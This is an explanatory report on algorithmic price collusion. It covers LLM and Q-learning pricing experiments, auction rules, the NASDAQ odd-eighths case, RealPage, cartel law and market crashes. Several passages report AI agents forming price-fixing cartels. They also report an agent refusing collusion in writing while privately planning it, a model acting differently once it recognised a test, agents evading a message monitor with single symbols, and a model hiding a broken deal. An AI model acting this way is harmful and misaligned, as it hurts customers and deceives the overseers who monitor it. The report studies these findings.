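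| Three patient LLMs | $2.00 | +36% | 208 |
| Four patient LLMs | $1.63 | +11% | 542 |
| Five patient LLMs | $1.51 | +3% | never |
| Large and small LLM, both patient | $1.78 | +21% | 458 |

Where prices never settled, the table gives the lowest price in the final period, averaged over the runs.

Collusion weakens when one seller is patient and the other is myopic, because both must meet the patience condition and a myopic seller can't. Prices still didn't fall to the competitive level. In a typical run, the patient agent stayed at about $1.65 to avoid a price war, and the myopic one charged about $1.60. A seller can charge more when its rival keeps its price up, and against a rival at $1.65, the price that maximizes immediate profit is about $1.55.

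The instruction has to be blunt to have this effect. When Fish and colleagues rewrote P2 to describe earlier profit as always preferable to later profit, prices stayed at $1.69. The agents mentioned price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often as before, possibly because the new sentence drew their attention to the future.

Unequal data weakens collusion because a seller can't punish a price cut that it doesn't notice. If the rival notices a cut with probability ρ, the patience condition from the previous section becomes

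δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − collusive profit + ρ × (collusive profit − competitive profit))

With the earlier profits of $18, $10 and $4, the threshold is 0.57 if the rival always notices, 0.73 if it notices half the time and 0.93 if it notices one time in ten. In the experiment, the agent without price data held its price at about $1.60. Its better-informed rival first tried a higher price, got no response and eventually undercut it at $1.55.

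The pairing with a Q-learning program failed for another reason. The program had learned to set prices against a copy of itself. It jumped between prices according to its table, while the LLM agent held its price steady to encourage the program to do the same. Eventually the LLM agent cut its price too. This fits the finding of Eschenbaum and colleagues that Q-learning programs stop colluding when they meet an unfamiliar rival. But the experiment ran for only 1,000 periods, which is very short for a Q-learning program, so it can't show whether the pair would eventually have learned to collude.

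Keppo and colleagues compare prices with three, four and five sellers to $1.47, but that is the competitive price for two sellers. Their demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. The corrected increases over the competitive price are about 46%, 23% and 15%. Extra sellers still help customers, as they did with Q-learning programs, but even five agents, which never settled on a common price, charged well above the competitive level.

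The three-seller result is also odd because the cartel price for three sellers in this market happens to be exactly $2.00. The agents may have found this price by experiment, or they may have settled on a round number they could all easily guess.

A difference in model size slowed the agents down but had almost no effect on the price, because both agents were still patient and fully informed. In a typical run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady, averaging $1.82, and wrote about avoiding price wars 97 times in the first 344 periods. The smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, experimented more and gradually came to follow the larger one. The larger model then cut its price to about $1.75, just below the smaller one's, which won it extra sales without starting a price war.

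As a check, Keppo and colleagues ran the main pairings five times each with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents raised the price by 57%, to $2.31. Pairing agents with different levels of patience reduced the rise to 36%, and giving them unequal data reduced it to 42%. Both differences again lowered the price, but they left much more of the overcharge in place. The $2.31 price was also 39 cents above the cartel price. By the demand formula, each agent would have earned only about 7% more than under competition, even though customers lost a great deal.

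### Sellers that can talk

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied LLM agents trading in a continuous double auction, the order-book format that stock exchanges use. Five sellers had metal that cost them $80 a lot, and five buyers valued it at $100 a lot. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. In 10 of the 20 sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers.

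When the sellers could exchange messages, their asking prices became more alike, and a second LLM that scored their written reasoning found more signs of coordination. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. But the five sellers together earned less with messages, $451 per session compared with $613. These figures imply roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The buyers were holding out for better prices, and many trades never happened. The uncertainty ranges overlap for both prices and profits, so neither difference is firm.

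The benchmark is also weaker than in the pricing experiments. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price. With five buyers and five sellers who each want to trade one lot, any price between $80 and $100 balances supply and demand. A price above $90 could therefore come from sellers each bargaining hard on their own.

Pressure from a boss had a much larger effect. In some sessions, the sellers' instructions included a message from the chief executive saying that management was tracking their average trade price and would decommission them if they did not keep healthy margins. The average price rose to $96.26, but total profit fell to $378. The message encouraged high prices more directly than high profits, so the agents were partly following instructions.

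In other sessions, the researchers warned the sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the license of any seller that colluded. An LLM overseer read the messages, and after a blatant attempt at collusion, all sellers were limited to five characters per message. Some kept communicating with single symbols, such as a tilde or a downward arrow, apparently to propose holding or lowering their prices. Even so, the average price fell to $86.24. When the sellers faced both the overseer and the chief executive's message, the average price was $96.16, almost the same as without the overseer.

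### Vending machine cartels

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from the AI testing company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email each other. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited three rivals into a cartel that charged $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to a summary by Claude World.

In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that only Claude Fable 5 initiated price collusion when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a separate set of Andon's business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

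Some of Fable 5's collusion would be hard to catch by reading its emails. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* describes a case where the model refused a cartel invitation in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Without the private notes, an investigator would see a refusal followed by similar prices, which honest competition can also produce.

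In July, Andon ran the Arena with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents emailed one another under pseudonyms and began coordinating once they learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to the TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

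TechFeed reported that Andon counted 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 dropped one deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which both competitors undercut Kimi K3. Calculating how often each model broke its agreements would also require the total number it made.

Sellers that exchange messages can agree on a price without years of trial and error, but they still have an incentive to cheat. A cartel member that cheats by cutting its price can help customers by bringing prices down. The firm using that agent may be liable for an illegal agreement that never earned it anything, because in many countries, including the United States, agreeing to fix prices is an offense whether or not the parties stick to it.

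### Instructions and test awareness

All of these agents had profit as their main goal, and most had no instruction to obey competition law. Andon told its agents to do whatever it took to maximize their bank balance. A company that deploys a pricing agent would probably add some rules. In Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5-mini experiments, a plain instruction not to collude led two patient agents to charge $1.04, just above cost. By the demand formula, each would have earned about a tenth of the competitive profit at that price. Few firms would keep an instruction that cut their profits this much, and regulators would find it hard to check whether a firm had kept it.

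Commercial pressure may push instructions the other way. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, used a second LLM to improve the instructions of two pricing agents. After each round of simulated markets, this optimizer read the records and rewrote the guidance that both agents shared. Tian barred it from using the guidance to pass secret information between the agents. After three rounds, the agents' prices were steadier and each agent's profit was closer to its share of what a cartel would earn. By then, the guidance recommended keeping the price gaps between sellers stable and avoiding ties. It also worked in markets that weren't used in the optimization.

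Total profit hardly changed, however, because the agents were already charging more than the competitive price before the optimization. The two agents also shared one set of instructions, so Tian's result applies most directly to rivals that buy their pricing agent from the same vendor. If each firm optimized its own instructions, optimization might lead to undercutting instead, as the contest between P1 and P2 suggests.

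A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that formed fewer cartels than its predecessors, but it recognized that it was in a simulation and sometimes turned down collusion to avoid punishment. Such a model might collude more in a real shop if it concluded that nobody was watching, while a model that had treated the simulation as a game with no real customers might collude less. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 recognized that a proposed deal could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, and then proposed similar coordination anyway.

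Testing whether a model colludes is more reliable than asking it. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether using it to help set prices would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers. ChatGPT answered that it would not, and that such coordination is illegal in many places. But an earlier version of GPT-4 had produced the high prices in their main experiment.

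## How market rules and shared software help or hinder collusion

A firm chooses its own agent's model and instructions, but an exchange, a shopping platform or a software vendor usually sets the rules for how rival agents interact. Those rules can determine whether the agents collude. The clearest evidence comes from simulated auctions in which researchers changed only the payment rule, and the same two programs went from paying almost the full value of an item to paying about a quarter of it.

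### First-price and second-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, while in a second-price auction the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. Websites sell advertising space in auctions like these, often in a fraction of a second, and many advertisers have software bid for them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs bid against each other in first-price and second-price auctions for an item worth $1 to each of them. The programs could bid from 5 to 95 cents in steps of 5 cents, and each won half of the ties. In both formats, the competitive outcome is for both programs to bid 95 cents. They ran each format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. The programs settled on 95 cents in the second-price auctions, but the seller received an average of 24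 cents in the first-price auctions.

Neither program could follow a trigger strategy, because each kept only one Q-value per bid and no record of earlier auctions. The low bids resulted from how the programs coordinated their bids again after one of them had changed its bid.

Suppose both programs bid 30 cents in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns an average of 35 cents. Eventually, one of them tries 35 cents, wins every auction and earns 65 cents. A bid of 60 cents would also win every time but would cost more, so the program learns to stay one step above its rival. The rival now wins nothing, so it tries other bids until it also reaches 35 cents. Each program again wins half the time, but earns only 32.5 cents. The first program's Q-value for 30 cents still reflects the 35 cents it used to earn, because a program updates only the Q-value of the bid it has just made.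 It therefore goes back to 30 cents, and if the rival tries a lower bid at about the same time, both are back where they started. Bids move up and down without climbing far.

In a second-price auction, a program that outbids a rival's 30 cents pays 30 cents whether it bids 35 or 95, so it has no reason to keep its bid close to the rival's. The rival can win again only by matching or beating the new bid, which may be much higher. The two programs' bids therefore tend to meet at a higher amount each time. Nothing brings the bids back down, and they end up at 95 cents.

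Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested other explanations for why bids stayed low in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. The results hardly changed when the programs could try only neighboring bids, so the risk of losing money on large experimental jumps does not seem to be what keeps first-price bidders stuck. When both formats started at 40 cents and the programs explored enough, the second-price bidders climbed back to 95 cents while the first-price bidders stayed low. This suggests that second-price bids are not high simply because the bidders never discover low ones. Adding an artificial pull toward lower bids did produce low bids in second-price auctions too.

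The theory of deliberate cartels, by contrast, suggests that second-price auctions are more vulnerable to collusion. With 19 possible bids, two patient bidders can sustain equal low bids at nearly the same δ in both formats, at least 0.49 in first-price auctions and 0.51 in second-price auctions. But taking turns to win requires a δ of about 0.63 in first-price auctions and only 0.03 in second-price auctions. A seller worried about human cartels might therefore avoid second-price auctions, even though they are the better choice against simple learning programs.

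### Telling bidders what would have won

In 2019, Google switched its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. It also began telling bidders, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. A bidding program can use this figure to calculate what every possible bid would have earned and update all its Q-values at once.

This feedback breaks the cycle because, when both programs have moved from 30 to 35 cents, each can calculate that a bid of 30 cents would now win nothing. Its Q-value for 30 cents falls, which removes the incentive to return to that bid. In 500 simulations with this feedback, the programs competed almost perfectly, with bids reaching about 90 cents.

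The same information could help more capable bidders collude. As Banchio and Skrzypacz acknowledge, a program that stores its rival's recent bids could learn to punish high bids or to take turns. Feedback didn't guarantee competitive bids from language models either. In the auctions run by Fish and colleagues, the GPT-4 bidders received the lowest winning bid after every round, yet the wording of their instructions still affected how much they bid.

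Adding competition reduced collusion, but less reliably. A third Q-learning bidder made collusion harder when δ was 0.99, but collusion returned when δ was 0.999. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added an outsider that bid at random, the two programs mostly bid 60 or 65 cents, although 50 cents would have earned them more. These results all depend on the learning method. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) describes the revenue gap as a result for specific implementations of identical Q-learning bidders.

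### The dealers who avoided odd eighths

In the early 1990s, US stock prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Competing dealers on NASDAQ, an electronic stock market, posted the prices at which they would buy and sell each stock. If they had used every price equally, about half of their quotes would have ended in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found almost no odd-eighth quotes in 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple. Without odd eighths, the gap between the best buying price and the best selling price couldn't be smaller than 25 cents.

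The US Department of Justice later described the dealers' rule, under which a dealer whose own buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart changed its quotes only in steps of 25 cents. For example, three dealers might offer to buy a stock at $19.50, $19.75 and $20.00, and to sell it at $20.25, $20.50 and $20.75 respectively. The best prices are then $20.00 and $20.25. A dealer who wanted to pay $20.125 had to break the rule or bring its own two prices closer together, and closer prices raised the risk that it would have to sell when it wanted to buy.

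According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 24 Major Nasdaq Securities Firms With Fixing Transaction Costs* (1996), traders enforced the convention by calling anyone who quoted an eighth and telling them to correct it, and some refused to deal with repeat offenders. Firms taught new traders that quoting eighths in these stocks was unprofessional. Yet the same dealers traded in eighths with one another on Instinet, a separate trading system that the public didn't see.

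On May 26 and 27, 1994, newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's findings. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that on May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and the average gap between buying and selling prices fell by nearly 50%. Apple's dealers did the same on the next trading day. In the two stocks for which the researchers had each dealer's quotes, virtually all the dealers changed together.

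Godek's *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996) offers an explanation that doesn't involve collusion. Under preference trading, brokers send orders to a favored dealer who matches the best price, whoever posted it. Dealers then have little reason to improve their quotes, since doing so wins few extra customers. This may well have kept the gaps wide, but it doesn't explain why they narrowed overnight on May 27, when brokers' routing arrangements didn't change.

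Anonymity gives a further clue to what held the convention together. From January 1997, new rules put dealers' anonymous orders on electronic networks into the public list of best prices, next to quotes that carried a dealer's name. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003), in *Market Maker Quotation Behavior and Pretrade Transparency*, compared the two. When anonymous orders alone set the best price, they used odd price steps about 49% of the time. When a single named dealer set it, the figure was about 12%. Dealers paid a fee to post anonymously and nothing to post under their own names, which suggests that they expected retaliation for a narrow quote. (They may also have wanted to hide large positions that they were selling off, and one of the researchers chaired the trading firm that supplied the data.)

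The comparison complicates the usual case for transparency, because customers need to see prices but rarely need to know which dealer posted them. Knowing the dealer's name lets rivals punish a price cut. An anonymous order book would hide the same information from learning programs.

### How price steps limit competition

A wide minimum price step can keep prices high even without a convention. Suppose two market makers sell a share that costs each of them $10.00, and they split the customers when their prices tie. If prices move in steps of 10 cents, both can charge $10.20. Each then earns 20 cents from half the customers, and neither would gain by cutting its price to $10.10, because it would earn only 10 cents from each customer. At $10.30, undercutting is profitable, because 20 cents from every customer is more than 30 cents from half of them. The highest stable markup is therefore two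 steps, which is 25 cents when prices move in eighths of a dollar and 2 cents when they move in pennies.

*Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns* (Kandel and Marx, 1997) uses a model of this kind to explain the missing odd eighths. When several prices are stable, dealers need a way to choose among them, and "use only quarters" is an easy rule to remember.

*Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (Cartea, Chang and Penalva, 2022) studied which stable prices learning programs choose when they see only their own noisy profits, not their rivals' prices. It proved that, under several learning methods, the programs settle on one of the stable prices, though not necessarily the lowest. Smaller price steps help customers because they bring the highest stable price closer to the competitive one. Basic Q-learning programs, by contrast, often charged more than the highest stable price. One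 market maker could end up earning less than the other without ever correcting its mistake.

Smaller price steps also slow learning, as they did for Colliard and colleagues' market makers. An exchange therefore benefits from penny prices only if traders use programs that learn quickly enough to compete at those prices.

Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, proved that market makers' average quotes approach competitive prices as the step shrinks toward zero, if their programs learn to eliminate internal regret. A program has internal regret if it would have earned more by using a different price every time it used a particular one. The proof requires a technical condition on the asset's value.

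### Ranking rules that reward price cuts

A shopping platform can influence sellers without setting prices, because it decides which offers customers see first. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) uses theory and simulations with Q-learning sellers to study rules that give a seller more exposure when it cuts its price.

Showing customers only the cheapest offer can make collusion slightly easier to sustain, even though it rewards undercutting. In the earlier example, sellers earned $10 a day by colluding, $4 by competing and $18 by undercutting, so the patience condition required a δ of at least 0.57. Suppose the ranking rule raises the profit from undercutting to $20, because the cheaper seller gets every customer, and lowers the competitive profit to $1. The threshold falls to (20 − 10)/(20 − 1), or 0.53, because the lower profits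 in the price war that follows outweigh the extra gain from undercutting.

Under a better rule, the platform keeps the seller that cut its price in the prominent position for some time, even if a rival matches the new price. If the seller then earns $8 a day during the price war instead of $1, the threshold rises to (20 − 10)/(20 − 8), or 0.83. If it earns more than $10, collusion fails however patient the sellers are. In Johnson and colleagues' simulations, too, getting the full benefit could require rules that depended on past behavior and treated sellers unequally.

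Treating sellers unequally is awkward for a platform that has promised them a neutral ranking. The platform's interests also only partly match its customers'. If it takes a percentage of each sale, lower prices can bring in more buyers but reduce its fee on each item.

### Rival petrol stations with pricing software

Buying the same software can also link competing sellers. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes a study in which collusion seemed to require agents to use the same learning algorithm and start learning at the same time. The researchers concluded that such collusion is exceedingly unlikely in financial markets. A vendor that sells the same software to many competitors at once could create both conditions.

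The best-known field evidence comes from Germany's petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, and since 2013 they have had to report every price change to a public database. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used those records to estimate the software's effect on profit margins.

The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from behavior. A station that switches to an algorithm should change its prices more often and by different amounts, and respond faster to its rivals. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if several of these measures showed sudden, lasting changes at about the same time. Many stations showed such changes around the middle of 2017.

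Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy the software when it expects its margins to change anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions made at brand headquarters. A brand's decision to adopt the software across its network makes each of its stations more likely to use it, and that decision has little to do with local conditions.

In a 2020 draft, the researchers estimated that adoption raised margins by an average of 9% at stations with local competitors and had no such effect at stations without any. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted, but rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which would be consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

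Better forecasting alone doesn't easily explain the pattern. If the software simply helped stations predict demand, stations with no competitors and stations that were the only adopter in a pair should have benefited too. Keppo and colleagues suggest a possible reason why both stations must adopt, based on their own experiments, in which an LLM agent and a Q-learning program couldn't interpret each other's prices well enough to coordinate. But the German data don't record what the software was doing. Assad and colleagues inferred adoption rather than observing it, and they couldn't tell whether both stations in a pair used the same product. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice as substantial, though that evidence establishes the size of the effect better than its cause.

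### RealPage and pooled rental data

In the petrol market, each program could see its rivals' posted prices. Rivals' confidential data is more valuable, and according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products, AIRM and YieldStar, used such data from competing landlords to recommend apartment rents. RealPage is the largest US provider of commercial software for setting these rents. The data included rental applications, newly signed leases, renewal offers and how full the landlords expected their buildings to be. Much of it came directly from the programs that landlords used to manage their leases.

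This kind of data removes a landlord's uncertainty about its rivals. A landlord with ten empty apartments might lower the rent because it fears that nearby buildings are about to lower theirs. If the software's data on signed leases shows that those buildings are renting at full price, the software can recommend waiting. The landlords don't need to communicate directly because they all have contracts with the same hub.

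The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. It alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed with RealPage to share sensitive information and to use software designed to align their prices. It also alleged that RealPage had used its data to monopolize the market for rent-setting software.

Some of the alleged harm came from ordinary features of RealPage's software rather than from learning. The software calculated a price floor and ceiling from competitors' data, and its recommendations could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. A "sold-out" rule raised the recommended rent once a type of apartment had reached its target occupancy. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies at user meetings RealPage hosted.

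The settlement separates runtime operation, when the software recommends a rent for a particular building, from training, when RealPage builds the underlying model. Its main restrictions are:

| Practice | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Recommending rents | No confidential data from competing properties, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models | Confidential data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
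| Local models | Existing models may not isolate areas smaller than a state, and new ones may not isolate areas smaller than the country |
| Price limits | Any limit must allow falls as large as rises, and the landlord must set it |
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must choose its own settings and stay free to reject a price |
| Surveys and meetings | No new surveys of competitors' confidential data and no discussion of pricing strategies |

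A monitor will check compliance for at least three years, and the Justice Department may inspect RealPage's code. The settlement lasts seven years, although the department can end it after four. Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in May 2026. The same court approved a settlement with the landlord Greystar in March, according to Fowler's *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (2026). By the start of July, it had also entered a final judgment covering another landlord, LivCor, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026).

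The settlement breaks up the pool of confidential data but leaves the shared software in place. A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on mostly as usual.

How much the restrictions help depends on whether collusion required confidential data. Keppo and colleagues read their experiment with unequal data as support for the department's case. But in that experiment, one agent could no longer see its rival's posted prices, which landlords can still look up. The German petrol stations raised their margins using only public prices. Rents are harder to compare than petrol prices because apartments differ and landlords may offer private discounts, so confidential lease data probably helped landlords more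 than it would have helped petrol stations.

### What cartel law requires

US and EU cartel law both require some form of contact or understanding between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a lawsuit can't proceed on parallel behavior alone and must also allege facts that suggest an agreement. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty reaches somewhat further because it prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. EU law still allows a firm to watch its rivals' prices and adapt to them on its own.

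Tacit collusion is therefore generally legal, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes, and investigators look for evidence of communication. In the NASDAQ case, they listened to about 4,500 hours of recorded calls between traders, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996). The settlement still specified that parallel conduct alone could not establish a violation of its terms. If Q-learning programs had learned to skip odd eighths, customers would have paid just as much, but investigators would have had no calls to use as evidence.

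Shared software falls between these cases, and courts have examined what the vendor did. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The EU's highest court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, holding that buying the same program as a competitor was not by itself a restraint of trade. The software didn't pool the hotels' confidential data, and the hotels remained free to ignore its recommendations.

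### The new laws in California and New York

California's AB 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not, to recommend or influence a price. The law bans using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which was already illegal, and bans coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. Its most practical change may be that someone who sues under California's cartel law no longer has to give facts that tend to rule out independent action, though they must still show that an agreement is plausible.

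New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only residential rents. It targets software that collects prices or lease information from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other terms. A company breaks the law if it knowingly or recklessly helps landlords avoid competing by supplying this software, and a landlord that follows the recommendations may break it too. The law covers historical as well as current data, so it is stricter than the RealPage settlement, which allows training on confidential leases that ended long enough ago.

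Both laws address shared pricing software, but neither covers programs that learn to collude independently. Two shops could each train their own Q-learning program, and the programs could learn to punish price cuts, without the shops sharing an algorithm, pooling data or coercing anyone. AB 325 is harder to apply when two shops use the same company's language model. The model might count as a common pricing algorithm if it receives the competitor's prices, but a plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

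### Whether to ban parallel pricing

Lawmakers could drop the agreement requirement and make parallel high prices illegal in themselves. The main argument against this is that competition also produces parallel prices. Two competing wine shops with the same costs charge the same price, and both raise it when wholesale prices go up. To distinguish parallel high prices from competitive ones, a court would need to know the competitive price, which nobody knows exactly outside a simulation.

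In an example from Onger and Foscari's model of market making, a share is equally likely to be worth anything from $9 to $11, and customers know its exact value but market makers don't. Competing market makers buy at $9.50 and sell at $10.50, just breaking even on average. If the range widens to between $8 and $12, they buy at $9 and sell at $11. The gap between the two prices doubles without any collusion, but a regulator who saw only the prices might suspect a cartel.

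A ban would also be hard to obey, because a seller can't easily set prices without considering how its rivals will respond. An order to ignore rivals would stop the seller from matching their discounts, so mistaken penalties could discourage the price cuts that the law is meant to encourage.

Regulators could instead restrict the algorithm, which they can inspect and test, unlike a manager's thoughts. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, proved that one broad class of programs reaches near-competitive prices in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used. These programs learn to stop using any price that has almost always earned less than some other price would have. They drop the highest prices first, because a lower price earns more in that round whatever the rival charges. Once both programs have dropped those, the next-highest prices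 fail the same test, and this continues until prices are within two steps of the competitive level.

Nisan and Zerah's class excludes Q-learning programs because they will accept a lower profit today for a higher one later. This willingness lets them learn to avoid price wars, but firms also need it to plan introductory discounts. A rule that allowed only programs in the class would therefore ban some useful planning along with collusion. The rule would also need careful drafting, because Nisan and Zerah proved that a weaker and more familiar standard, under which a program must eventually do as well as the best single fixed price, still permits collusion.

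Another option is to leave the software alone and penalize market outcomes that suggest collusion. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in the two-good market where Lin and colleagues' LLM agents had divided the products between them. They ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules. With no rules against collusion, the agents colluded severely in 50% of runs. Adding a written prohibition to their instructions brought no reliable improvement. When a separate program checked public market results for signs of collusion and imposed penalties from a published schedule, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

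The agents were the same in all three cases, so the enforced penalties caused the difference in results. The researchers measured collusion by how much the firms specialized and how concentrated each market became. But firms can also specialize without colluding, and a real regulator would have to distinguish the two.

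## How trading rules turn a shock into a crash

Rules set by exchanges, brokers and funds also determine who has to sell after a price falls, and those sales can turn a small shock into a crash.

### The feedback loop

The loop begins when news or a large order lowers a price. Some holders then reach a limit at which a rule requires them to sell. Their orders use up the highest standing offers to buy, so the price falls again and more holders reach their limits.

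Let g be the further fall that each unit of fall causes. If a shock lowers the price by 2% and g is 0.6, forced selling lowers it by another 1.2%, then by 0.72%, and so on. Adding up all the rounds gives

total fall = first fall × (1 + g + g² + …) = first fall / (1 − g)

which is 2% / 0.4, or 5%. With g at 0.9, the same shock produces a fall of 2% / 0.1, or 20%. Raising g by half therefore makes the crash four times as deep.

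If g is 1, every round is as large as the first and the sum has no limit. After ten rounds the price is down 20% and still falling. The fall stops only when the forced sellers have nothing left to sell, when enough other buyers arrive, or when the exchange halts trading.

The value of g is the amount of selling the rules require when the price falls by 1%, divided by the amount of selling it takes to push the price down by 1%. If a 1% fall forces holders to sell $30 million of stock, and $50 million of selling lowers the price by 1%, g is 30/50, or 0.6. If the 9.2% crash in Wang and Saxena's simulation counts as the first fall and the 17.3% crash as the total, their selling agents had a g of about 0.47.

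In a real market, g changes as the price falls. Many traders choose round numbers for their stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price reaches a set level. A fall may therefore trigger little selling until the price reaches $100, and then speed up. Bargain hunters lower g. If each 1% fall also attracts $10 million of buying, net selling is only $20 million and g drops to 0.4. The formula is better at showing how fragile a market is than at predicting where the price will end up.

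### Rules that force investors to sell

The broker in the earlier margin example sold a customer's stock once, after the price had fallen about 29%. Other rules require some selling after every fall.

A leveraged exchange-traded fund (ETF) promises a multiple of an index's daily return. To deliver twice the return, a fund with $100 million of investors' money holds $200 million of stock. If the index falls 5%, the stock is worth $190 million and the investors' money has shrunk to $90 million. The fund now needs only $180 million of stock, so it sells $10 million. A fund that promises three times the return would have to sell $30 million. Both funds buy after the index rises.

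A volatility-targeting fund, also called a volatility-control fund, tries to keep the swings in its value the same size. Suppose it aims for volatility of 10% a year and puts all its money in stocks when the market's volatility is 10%. If the market's volatility doubles, the fund cuts its stock holdings to half its money. It may have to sell even after prices have recovered, because a sharp rise also increases measured volatility.

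These rules work at different speeds. A crypto exchange can close a customer's position within seconds. Leveraged ETFs typically adjust their holdings near the end of each trading day, and volatility-targeting funds may spread their sales over days or weeks. A slow rule gives other investors more time to buy, but it can also keep the selling going long after the first shock.

### Why g rises when market makers withdraw

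Crashes also reduce how much selling a market can absorb. Suppose a market maker is willing to risk losing $10,000 in an hour. When the price typically moves by 1% an hour, the market maker can hold $1 million of stock. When the price starts moving by 2% an hour, the market maker can hold only $500,000, so it offers to buy less. It may also buy less because it suspects that the sellers know something it doesn't, or because it already holds as much stock as its risk limit allows.

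In the example above, $50 million of selling lowered the price by 1%. If market makers withdraw a third of their offers, about $33 million is enough to lower it by that much, so g rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the 2% shock ends in a 20% fall instead of a 5% one. If they withdraw half their offers, g is 1.2 and each round of selling is larger than the one before. The forced sellers' rules are the same in all three cases. Market makers' risk limits are therefore coordination rules too, since one firm's selling can cause price swings that make other firms stop buying.

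### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stock indices fell 5% to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. The staffs of the two main US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades on the Chicago exchange CME. One contract was then worth about $55,000. Worries about European government debt had unsettled traders all day, and the indices were already down more than 4% before the sudden fall. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to about $2.65 billion.

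| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for its stocks |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders and other buyers absorb the first sales |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have built up, and the price falls about 3% |
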